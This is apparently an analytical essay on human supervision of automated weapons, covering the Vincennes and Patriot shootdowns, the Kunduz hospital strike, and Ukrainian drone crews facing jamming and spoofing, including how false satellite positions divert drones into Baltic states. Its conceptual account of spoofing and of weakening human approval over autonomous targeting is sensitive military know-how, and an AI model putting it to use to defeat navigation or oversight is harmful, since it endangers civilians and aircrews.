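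Rogers and his team were at the scene but worked in a dark operations room, surrounded by screens. They had other information to check against, but most of it did not help. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be civilian. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he relied on his air defence adviser, who had the correct figure on his console but did not look. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of the operators who had reported the descent.

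Investigators never fully explained that report. Medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening reject data that does not fit. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, describe another possible cause. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number a nearby frigate was using for it, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen correct data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of data for the airliner. To reject this data, the crew would have needed to know that the track number had changed.

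The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its real height and the captain had other reasons for suspicion. Some of those reasons were weaker than they seemed. For example, an airline pilot listening to another frequency would leave a warning unanswered, just as one would expect a hostile pilot to do. Local instructions also told crews to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered that rule corrected.

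The frigate that had supplied the new track number, USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and received the same radar data. Its captain, David Carlson, did not consider the aircraft a threat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, the *Sides*'s radar showed the aircraft climbing. A U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the frigate's specialists had correctly identified the civilian code, but Carlson did not learn this until minutes after the crash. Carlson wrote as a critic of the *Vincennes*, but the recorded data supports him on the altitude.

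This is the closest the incident records come to a controlled comparison. Both crews were in the strait and had much the same data, but the crew of the *Sides*, with less advanced equipment, judged it better. The *Vincennes* was also in a gun battle, with a jammed gun and a hard turn at 30 knots that threw loose objects around the operations room. Its crew was closer but had no better information about the aircraft, and had much more to distract them. The correct assessment on the *Sides* did not stop the captain of the *Vincennes* from firing, which shows that noticing an error is not enough to prevent its consequences.

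### Nearby operators who trusted a wrong label

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. Operators near the launchers see the results as symbols on a screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado jet and, about a week later, a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen in total.

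For the Tornado, Bode and Watts draw on the British military inquiry. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed it was heading for them. They sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired.

The system's designers had based its criteria for such missiles on the many types in the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were loose enough to include a friendly aircraft. No enemy had deceived the system. The identification check was a poor second source because a missile does not reply, and a friendly jet does not either if the equipment at either end is faulty. Exercises had already revealed problems with the check, and the Defense Science Board, which reviewed the Patriot's performance, was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed them.

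The officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The US Army had reduced operators' training between the two wars with Iraq because it was confident in the system's automatic mode. A more experienced crew might have known that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but they would still have needed something to check its classifications against.

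The operators were close to the airspace they were defending, but they could not see the aircraft, and their unit was working on its own. The air controllers were further away but were the people most likely to know that a Tornado was in the area. After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get permission from the Air Force's controlling authority before firing. This moved the decision to somebody with better information about friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent years working on the system, thought the change also "took Patriot out of the fight", because incoming ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask for permission.

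Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, also attribute the shootdowns to excess trust, but make a different case for proximity. They recommend stationing electronic warfare specialists near the front, where they could update the software of uncrewed aircraft directly instead of over a data link that an enemy might attack. They do not test the idea. It could help with a fault like the Patriot's criteria, which somebody could have narrowed before the battery went into action, but it would not have helped the lieutenant during the minute before launch.

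### A crew overhead that chose the wrong building

In the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the crew noticed that a location was wrong and then corrected it badly. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from one side, attacked a trauma centre run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military investigation that November.

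The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that insurgents had reportedly occupied. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing, and an electronics failure cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. The crew then moved to an orbit about eight miles away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. The greater distance made the targeting system less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building.

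The crew realised that a field could not be the target. They had a verbal description from Afghan troops, passed on by American special forces who could not see the building either, so they looked for the nearest large building that matched and found the hospital. The description and the coordinates seemed to conflict, and the crew had no reliable third source. They trusted the vague description over the precise coordinates, although the coordinates were right and the only error was in where the aircraft's sensors were pointed.

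When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the system pointed to the correct building. The crew now had good evidence that they had chosen the wrong one, but they kept relying on the description. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. At night, their sensors showed no sign that the building was protected.

Staff at the crew's headquarters in Bagram had information that could have prevented the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent them the hospital's coordinates. The staff had access to a list of sites that American forces must not attack, but did not notice that the coordinates matched a site on it. Twelve minutes into the attack, the charity telephoned Bagram to say that its hospital was under fire. The headquarters and the commander on the ground took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

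Lack of time does not explain most of this. The crew spent much longer searching for the building than the *Vincennes* had to identify the airliner, and the attack itself lasted almost half an hour. Another minute at headquarters might have helped, but a computer could have compared the target's coordinates with the list faster than any person. This check is easy to automate if the list and the aircraft's position are accurate.

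### The drone that Iran captured

The loss of an American RQ-170 in December 2011 is the only main case here in which anyone has alleged that an enemy falsified the data. The RQ-170 is a stealthy, remotely piloted reconnaissance drone. Iran displayed the aircraft, largely intact, after it came down well inside the country.

An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then sent false satellite positions so that it would land in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned and denied that Iran had brought it down.

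The Iranian claim of jamming the link is more plausible than the claim of faking satellite signals. Military satellite receivers can use encrypted signals, which are very hard to imitate, and inertial sensors should reveal a sudden change in the reported position. An attacker might get around the encryption by jamming the military signal if the receiver then switches to the civilian one, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. The damage to the drone's underside could have come from a landing at a slightly wrong height or from an ordinary crash.

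The United States has not released an investigation, so it is not known what the remote pilots saw, how long they had to react or what they tried. If the engineer is right, the jamming had already cut them off from the aircraft when the false positions arrived. A pilot on board could have checked the aircraft's position by looking outside, but aircraft on secret flights over Iran are uncrewed partly so that no pilot can be captured.

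### Whether the operator's role has shrunk

Bode and Watts argue that such incidents are signs of a wider change. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and found that, as engineers automated more of the work, operators moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it. At least 89 armed forces use such systems. In automatic mode, several short-range systems can detect a target and fire in about six seconds, which leaves a supervisor little time to understand the situation, let alone stop the weapon. Bode and Watts conclude that people's roles are now "minimal but impossibly complex", and they think governments have come to accept this arrangement as normal without openly debating it.

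In automatic mode, the Patriot can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". An American law requires an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but Hawley says that in practice this can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

Two airliner shootdowns from the study show how little a nearby crew may know. In 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, and its crew had no connection to civilian air traffic data. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor launcher shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. They had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, had about ten seconds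 to interpret the radar, and could not reach their superiors for permission. Iran's aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and, by mistake, not realigned its radar, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees.

These cases support the claim that operators lack time and information, but they are weaker evidence that automation has taken the decision away from operators. Rogers turned the firing key himself, and Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile. It is unknown how much the Buk's crew did by hand. The catalogue shows what the systems can do, but it relies partly on manufacturers' advertising, and the rules under which crews use the automatic modes are mostly secret. Apart from the Patriot, the study has little direct evidence of how operators' work changed over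 time.

The case for automation starts with the harm that delay can cause. In 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had watched an Iraqi aircraft for about an hour when the aircraft fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The captain had chosen not to engage. The attack led to the looser rules under which the *Vincennes* operated. The argument for automation is stronger for ballistic missiles. Hawley criticizes how the army automated the Patriot, but he considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly.

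The *Vincennes* incident also supports automation, because the ship's computer had the right altitude when the crew did not. A simple alarm could have alerted the captain that a spoken report contradicted the radar. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so a program that fired on its own would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran. If its designers had copied the local instruction to assume such aircraft were hostile, the program might have fired too.

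In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp accept that armed forces will let weapons act without people because machines handle more information faster. They still want commanders to be able to step back in when events fall outside the data, and they use Petrov as their example. However, Petrov had many minutes to decide, and the situations that most favour automation leave only seconds. Jensen and Sharp worry that operators will be too hesitant to overrule a machine, but they also want to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions, and the threat of punishment could make operators more hesitant.

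The disagreement is therefore partly about different targets. A ship's gun that shoots at a missile a few seconds away has to work automatically, so the useful human decisions come before the attack. An aircraft that takes several minutes to approach leaves operators time to check the system's output, if they have something to check it against. Bode and Watts recommend giving operators access to information from outside the system. They quote the French manufacturer Thales, which says the infrared camera for its Crotale air defence system lets the operator see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The description comes from the company's marketing, but such a camera is the kind of independent source that the Patriot crew lacked.

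### Why famous incidents give no success rate

| Case | Where the person was | Independent channel | Source of the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Bunker near Moscow | Little at first; knowledge of the enemy and the system | Probably sunlight on clouds | Caught it |
| Korean airliner, 1983 | Pilot behind the aircraft; controllers on the ground | The pilot's direct view | Radar operators followed the wrong aircraft | Controllers ignored the clue; 269 dead |
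| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | On board, in a gun battle | Correct altitude on a console; timetable | Stray signal and human misreporting | Added errors to accurate data; 290 dead |
| USS *Sides*, 1988 | On board, about 18 miles away | Civilian code and correct altitude | None in its own assessment | Judged correctly but did not stop the attack |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Near the launchers | Identification check, which failed | Loose software criteria | Trusted the wrong label; two dead |
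| Kunduz, 2015 | Aircraft overhead; headquarters at Bagram | List of protected sites, at headquarters | Inaccurate pointing and human error | Noticed the mismatch but chose the wrong building; at least 42 dead |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Remote control station | Unknown | Disputed: malfunction, or jamming and spoofing | Lost the drone |
| Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | In the launch vehicle | None that worked; no contact with superiors | Misaligned radar, by Iran's account | Missed it; 176 dead |

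These cases are famous for their outcomes, so counting the rows does not justify concluding that people at a distance do better, or that people in general do badly. Investigators spend months on a case in which a crew shoots down an airliner, but there is usually nothing to investigate when an operator glances at a second screen, decides that a contact is an airliner and returns to work. Even Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s.

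A small calculation shows how badly this can distort the picture. Suppose that people catch c errors and miss m, that every miss becomes public, and that only a share r of the catches does. The success rate in the public record is then

apparent rate = (r × c) / (r × c + m).

Suppose people catch 900 of 1,000 errors, one catch in 100 becomes public, and every missed error becomes a public disaster. The record then contains nine catches and 100 disasters, so the apparent success rate is about 8%, while the true rate is 90%. If people caught 990, the apparent rate would be about 50%. Nobody knows what share of catches becomes public in any armed force, and it probably differs between a crewed ship, which keeps a log, and a drone team whose missions are secret. Comparing locations by counting incidents would therefore partly measure which units keep and publish better records.

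Some missed errors also stay hidden. If false data leads to an attack on the wrong people in a place investigators cannot reach, the official record may list the attack as a success.

The Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. In the 2003 war, two of its 11 engagements (18%) shot down friendly aircraft, a rate the US Army called unacceptable. But operators also had to leave friendly aircraft alone, and allied forces flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out in its review that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The 18% is a fair measure of how often firing was a mistake, but not of how often operators corrected a wrong label, because nobody counted the labels they rejected.

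Records of success can also be misleading. Official figures from the 1991 Gulf War credited the Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A later congressional report put the figure below 9%. The official count was higher partly because it included cases in which a Patriot exploded near a Scud without necessarily destroying it. The army trusted the automatic mode and decided to train operators less partly because of the Patriot's reputation for success.

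First accounts are particularly unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares what Crowe told the public after the *Vincennes* attack with what the inquiry found. He had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, but it was climbing at a lower speed inside the corridor. The ship's report had contained the same altitude error, which investigators could correct because Aegis had kept a recording. Without such a recording, investigators depend much more on the memories of people who may have misread the data.

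To estimate operators' success rate, an armed force would have to log every time an operator doubted the data, including times when the doubt was wrong or nothing happened afterwards. It would also need a way to find errors that nobody suspected, for instance by comparing a random sample of routine decisions with recordings from other sensors.

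## Current wars: drone crews under jamming and spoofing

In Ukraine, both armies jam and spoof each other's drones every day, whereas in most of the incidents that investigators have studied closely, no enemy had falsified the data. The evidence on how crews cope comes mainly from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who all have reasons to leave things out, but it covers deliberate attacks on a scale that no experiment can match. The chance to correct an error depends heavily on the type of drone. The pilot of a small drone may be watching live video from a few kilometres away from the target, while a drone sent to attack a refinery may fly all night with nobody monitoring it.

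### Small drones with a pilot nearby

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that explode on impact. The pilot wears goggles showing the view from the drone's forward camera and may sit up to 10 kilometres away. The drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial sensors, so pilots found their way by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who usually had video from other reconnaissance systems tracking the target.

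This arrangement leaves no satellite position to spoof, and the navigator's second view gives the crew an independent way to identify the target. It also requires a lot of people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the number at three to six for a single FPV strike. Besides the pilot, the crew includes someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

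Crews easily notice jamming, because the drone stops obeying and usually crashes, but they can rarely restore control. Their most useful decisions come before take-off, when they can wait for a clear radio frequency or keep the drone on the ground while jammers are active. By Jajcay's tally, enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about accounted for another 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3%. He thinks the enemy's share would have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly active. In those cases the crew had noticed the problem and knew the safe response, but lacked the authority to choose it.

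In 43% of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded, and in about 10% it hit but failed to explode. If none of these categories overlap, crashes, flat batteries, misses and wrong targets together account for only about 10% of sorties. Mistaken identity was therefore a much smaller problem for this team than losing the link. But the targets were also fairly easy to identify, because another weapon had already hit most of them.

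The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes requests that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. This implies that the team turned down between three and five requests in ten. Some of those refusals were successful corrections, although they count as failures when success is measured in hits per request.

Even at short range, a hill or tall building between pilot and drone could block the signal, and the signal often weakened as the drone descended towards its target. Pilots sometimes got round this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way after they lost control.

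### Long-range strike drones

Ukrainska Pravda's *They set targets deep inside Russia on fire* (2025) describes a night launch by Ukraine's 14th Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Regiment. A driver and an operator chased each Liutyi, a drone that looks like a small aeroplane, down the runway in a car and controlled its take-off. Each drone then flew for five to eight hours. The regiment says some of its drones can fly 2,000 kilometres. Kyiv Post reports that operators in a similar unit, run by Ukrainian military intelligence, plan the route before launch.

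After take-off, correction depends on whether the drone has a link to its operator. Euromaidan Press' *FPV-style upgrade gives Ukrainian long-range UJ-26 Beaver drone real-time visuals* (2025) reports that the Beaver sends live thermal video to its operator. Its controls respond slowly, which suggests a satellite link. An operator could compare landmarks in the video with the map, as the participants in the Duke experiment did.

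The 14th Regiment says it can launch hundreds of drones in one mission. Giving each drone its own operator would require hundreds of operators from an army that is short of people, and an operator with many drones would have to choose which to check.

The regiment's success rates don't show how often false positions cause drones to miss. A battalion commander claimed 40–50% effectiveness, according to DroneXL (2025), while the regiment's press officer says in *These drones are hitting Russia’s energy sector* that as few as 30% of the drones hit their targets. Neither officer separates the drones that Russia shot down from those that went off course.

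### Ukrainian drones in NATO countries

In March 2026, while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, some of its drones came down in neighbouring NATO countries. The first crashed near a lake in Lithuania on 23 March, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, by Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Auvere is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, the probable target. Two more drones fell in Finland on 29 March.

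The most damaging case came on 7 May, when two drones hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres inside Latvia. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but Latvia's defence minister lost his job (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On 19 May, a Romanian fighter jet shot down a drone over Estonia. The incidents were still happening in November. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night during Ukrainian strikes (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). On 27 November, another drone briefly entered Latvia, and the Latvian military did not identify its origin (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

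The total is uncertain. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers the start of 2025 to May 2026, but its figure includes Russian drones and some that came from Belarus.

It is well established that several of these drones were Ukrainian. *Last week, Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* (Meduza, 2026) cites confirmations from officials in all three Baltic states, and from Finland's president for one of the two drones in Finland. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the Rēzekne drones were Ukrainian, even though admitting this was plainly against his country's interest.

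The cause is less certain. Officials in the region generally blame Russian electronic warfare, and the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) records heavy spoofing and jamming on 19 May. This makes interference a likely explanation, but doesn't prove that it diverted that drone.

Sources disagree about whether Russia sends the drones into NATO territory on purpose. Sybiha says it does, and refers to supporting intelligence in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026). Höller calls Sybiha's statement after Rēzekne the strongest public confirmation so far, but it came from a government that had to explain why its drones had hit an ally. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls claims of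 systematic, deliberate redirection "likely exaggerated" and attributes most cases to disrupted navigation. After an earlier crash in August 2025, the head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russia was jamming to protect important sites and was not aiming at Estonia, according to TVP World.

Ukraine's own spoofing supports the more cautious view. Warrior Maven reports that Ukraine uses its Pokrova system to divert Russian Shahed attack drones, and that monitors counted 151 of them entering Belarus in one month. An analyst explains that spoofing turns a drone gradually and can't just send it back. A defender can therefore push many drones into a third country just by steering them away from its cities.

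Estonia has fully investigated only the crash of August 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, which draws on Estonian news reports, reports that investigators had wreckage, explosive residue and residents' recordings. They concluded that the drone was probably Ukrainian and found no sign that Estonia was its target. They could not determine its exact route or whose actions had brought it there. Prosecutors closed the case because any further evidence would have had to come from Russia.

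### How a false position could turn a drone west

BB.lv's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. A false signal, stronger than the real one, makes the drone calculate a position too far east. The autopilot then steers west to return to the planned route, which takes the drone towards the Baltic states. The yacht captain in the Mediterranean trial made the same kind of correction by hand. If the false position were 50 kilometres too far east, a drone bound for Ust-Luga could end up near Auvere while its computer placed it over the port. False time signals could also make the computer restart or fail.

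Jamming could produce a similar result without anyone choosing the direction. If a drone lost its satellite position 500 kilometres from the target and continued on a heading 5 degrees wrong, it would end up about 44 kilometres to one side (500 × sin 5°). A drone's crash site is therefore poor evidence of whether Russia spoofed it, let alone why.

Lithuania has given the most detailed account of the transmitters. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres, and places them in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. These transmitters are unlikely to explain the drones that went astray near Ust-Luga, roughly 700 kilometres away. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth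 limits their reach. A transmitter on a 100-metre mast could reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 450 kilometres away, but a drone at 300 metres from only about 110 kilometres. Smaller transmitters close to the ports are a more likely cause. An Estonian lecturer quoted by ComplexDiscovery describes a network of jammers, reportedly on mobile phone masts, each covering a radius of about 25 kilometres.

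### Whether anyone could have redirected them

The official statements from the Baltic states, Finland and Ukraine do not mention whether any of the diverted drones had a working video or control link. Some may have been too cheap to carry one. Estonia's military commander said in ERR News' *EDF commander* that the drone at Auvere was either an attack drone or a decoy. A Ukrainian analyst in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* says that Ukraine protects some of its drones better than others, and decoys can be easier to spoof.

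At around 2 a.m. on 1 September, Estonia's air force detected about a dozen of the drones on radar near the border. Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, reports that one flew towards the Estonian city of Narva and then turned back, while another crossed the border further south. The radar operators could measure the drones' positions independently, but could only warn the public, send up jets or shoot. The Ukrainian units may have been able to send commands to some of their drones, but if they relied on the drones' own position reports, they had no reason to. The people who could notice the error may therefore have been in a different country from those who could correct it.

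Ukraine and the Baltic governments are trying to prevent further cases. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), in the Kyiv Independent, cites an official who said the two sides were in daily contact but would not say what measures they were considering. Estonia's defence minister urged Ukraine to tighten its control of the drones. A forbidden zone in the flight plan would not be enough, because a spoofed autopilot would check the boundary against a false position and not detect a crossing. Sharing radar tracks could help, but only with drones that can still receive a command.

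### Interceptors

Ukraine also uses small drones to shoot down incoming Shaheds. According to its top general, these interceptors accounted for 70% of the Russian drones shot down in the Kyiv region as of March 2026. The Financial Times' *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* explains that the first interceptors used short radio links, so their crews had to stay close and could become targets. Newer ones use a secure internet connection.

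The newspaper describes one flight that a pilot controlled from a basement in Kyiv, about 200 kilometres from the interception, which three Ukrainian officers observed on the ground. Two minutes into the flight, the pilot switched off the safety device. Software then marked a Russian drone with a green square and guided the interceptor towards it until the picture cut out. Another manufacturer, Wild Hornets, says a pilot in a hotel 500 kilometres away shot down two Shahed-type drones. It also says a pilot outside Ukraine flew an interceptor from 2,000 kilometres away, but does not claim a hit.

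Interceptor pilots have a better chance of correcting an error than a unit sending a drone to a distant refinery, because the flight is short and somebody watches the video throughout. If radar has guided the interceptor to the wrong place, the pilot sees empty sky and can search or give up. If the software marks a friendly aircraft, the pilot may recognise it, provided the camera shows it clearly and early enough. False satellite data is still a danger. Livingstone reports that Russian spoofing has steered interceptors, as well as strike drones, into NATO airspace.

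### What the technical responses change

*Fibre-optic control* replaces the radio link with a cable that unwinds behind the drone. An enemy cannot jam it, and the operator keeps a clear picture when the drone is close to the ground. The operator stays in place but gains no new source of information, so a decoy that looks convincing on camera can still fool them. The cable can snag or tangle, and Jajcay reported in 2025 that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubled the cost of a drone. Some of the pilots he spoke to refused to use it. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, later reported that fibre-optic drones dominate the battlefield.

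*Onboard target tracking* lets a drone finish an attack after the radio link fails. The pilot chooses a target, and software follows it for the last stretch. This makes jamming near the target less effective, but if the link has failed, no one can intervene. Tracking reduces human control less than it may seem to, because Jajcay's pilots were already letting drones coast into their targets without a link. According to CEPA, trees confuse the software and it sometimes mistakes glints in puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check its choice. They have to do this before they lose the video.

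*Navigation by camera or inertial sensors* deals with false satellite positions directly. A drone can use these sensors as an independent check on its satellite receiver. It can also ignore the receiver and navigate by them alone, though inertial sensors drift and a camera needs recognisable ground. CSIS describes navigation aids as routine in Ukraine but gives no success rates, and it is not known how many long-range drones carry them. The diversions suggest that some drones have no such backup, or that it failed over the dark forests and open water on the way to the Baltic ports.

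*Control from far behind the front* moves the operator to safety but does not itself make any data more reliable. It replaces a short radio link with an internet connection, which may pass through one company's satellites. An army that controls thousands of drones through one such network could lose contact with all of them at once. Russian forces discovered this risk when they used Starlink terminals to fly Shahed-type drones inside Ukraine. In January 2026, the Ukrainian government asked Starlink's founder, Elon Musk, to shut down this unauthorised use.

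| Response | Effect on the corrupted channel | Independent channel added | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic control | Removes the radio link | None | Stays in control, within reach of the cable |
| Onboard tracking | Removes the need for a link in the last stretch | None, if it uses the same camera | May lose control just before impact |
| Camera or inertial navigation | Reduces or ends dependence on satellites | Yes, if the drone compares it with the satellite position | No longer needed for navigation |
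| Control from far away | Replaces a short link with a long one | None | Stays in control from a safer place |

### Octopus and approval as a formality

Octopus is a Ukrainian interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. People set the rules beforehand and supervise, so they are on the loop. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents, because some drones would get through while operators were deciding.

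The number of targets supports this argument. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that interceptors brought down 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026, according to ThePrint. If the claim is correct, that is an average of about 44 an hour across the country. Russia also sends drones in waves of several hundred, so the peaks are much higher.

The type of target matters too. A Shahed has nobody on board, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so a mistaken shot is more likely to destroy a friendly drone than to hit an airliner. The risk to friendly drones is real. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian infantry switching on portable jammers whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. The case for Octopus would be weaker in the Baltic states, where airliners still fly. The Romanian pilots over Estonia identified their target by eye before they fired.

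The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how often Octopus chooses a wrong target and does not explain what its supervisors can see. If they see only what the interceptor's software reports, they cannot correct false data any better than the Patriot crews could. A separate radar picture showing friendly aircraft would give them a reason to intervene. They would still need a way to stop the whole group at once, since they would rarely have time to stop a single shot.

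The article's other example is a targeting system called Avengers, which searches video for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 items a week. People still confirm the targets and decide what to strike. At that rate, a new item arrives about every 50 seconds, so ten analysts on duty at all times would have about eight minutes for each if they did nothing else. The article warns that tired staff may begin to "rubber-stamp" the recommendations, but it reports no measurements showing that Ukrainian analysts do this.

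It proposes that commanders treat approval rates close to 100% under heavy workloads as a warning. This is a useful check, but approval should be high if the software is accurate. If 95% of its recommendations are correct, a perfect analyst would approve 95% of them. An analyst who approves 99% rejects only 1%, and so catches at most one error in five. Commanders can make this calculation only if they know the software's real error rate. They could also test the analysts directly by inserting recommendations they know to be false and counting how many the analysts reject.

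### The danger to nearby crews

Pilots of small drones benefit from local knowledge and a short link, but working near the front puts them in serious danger. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a Royal United Services Institute study, draws on field research with Ukrainian units up to August 2025. It found that Russian forces systematically search for drone pilots, radars and command posts, then attack them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. They do this partly to force the pilots back from the front.

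Even a small retreat reduces how far pilots can strike. A drone with a range of 10 kilometres can strike 7 kilometres beyond the front if its pilot is 3 kilometres behind it, but only 2 kilometres beyond if the pilot is 8 kilometres behind. Watling says the Russian attacks also aim to reduce Ukrainian surveillance flights. Those flights give the navigator a second view of the target, so attacks on nearby crews can deprive the remaining pilots of an independent source of information.

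The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The article does not name the brigade or say how many operators it had, so the figure is at best an extreme case. The general danger to operators is better documented. Trimble's *Ukraine Leverages Drone Warfare As New Offensive Season Begins* describes a zone of 10 to 15 kilometres on each side of the front in which small drones hunt anything that moves. A pilot 10 kilometres from a target on the front line is inside that zone. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield and is also setting up units to hunt Russian operators.

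Some benefits of being near the front may not require the pilot to be there. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence organisation, reports that most Ukrainian drone developers send technicians to the front to gather information and upgrade equipment. One company founder thinks that even developers working in Ukraine fall behind unless they stay near the fighting. He sells drones, which may bias his view, but jammers and frequencies do change quickly. Technicians could visit between attacks and pass on what they learn to pilots who work elsewhere.

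Field reports can't show how much accuracy an army would lose by moving its pilots back. Jajcay's team flew cheap radio-controlled drones at ground targets from up to 10 kilometres away. The pilot in Kyiv flew a newer interceptor over the internet, with tracking software, at a target in open sky. The equipment, the task and the danger differed as well as the distance. Successful flights are also more likely than failed ones to be made public, especially by manufacturers.

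A fair test would need crews to fly the same small drone from both near and far. But when the Financial Times described the long-distance flights, Ukraine had not yet extended long-distance control to the small quadcopters that soldiers fly from a few kilometres away. Fibre-optic control also requires the pilot, or at least a relay station, to be within a cable's length of the drone.

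## Supervising many systems or crewing each one: programmes and rules

Armed forces are choosing where to put operators before anyone has fairly tested nearby crews against distant ones. They can put a crew on every platform, have a crewed aircraft or ship direct uncrewed ones nearby, or have a distant team supervise a group. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), for example, are uncrewed jets that could each take orders from a fighter pilot or from an operator on the ground.

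The Air Force wants these jets to fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35. Cantwell writes in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* that they are meant to add combat power and lower risk in the most dangerous areas. The first models were flying by February 2026, according to AFA's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), but its moderator warned that being "real" is not the same as being "ready". Who should command the jets is still undecided. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* expects war games, large flying exercises and simulations to test people both in the air and on the ground.

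### One false position under three arrangements

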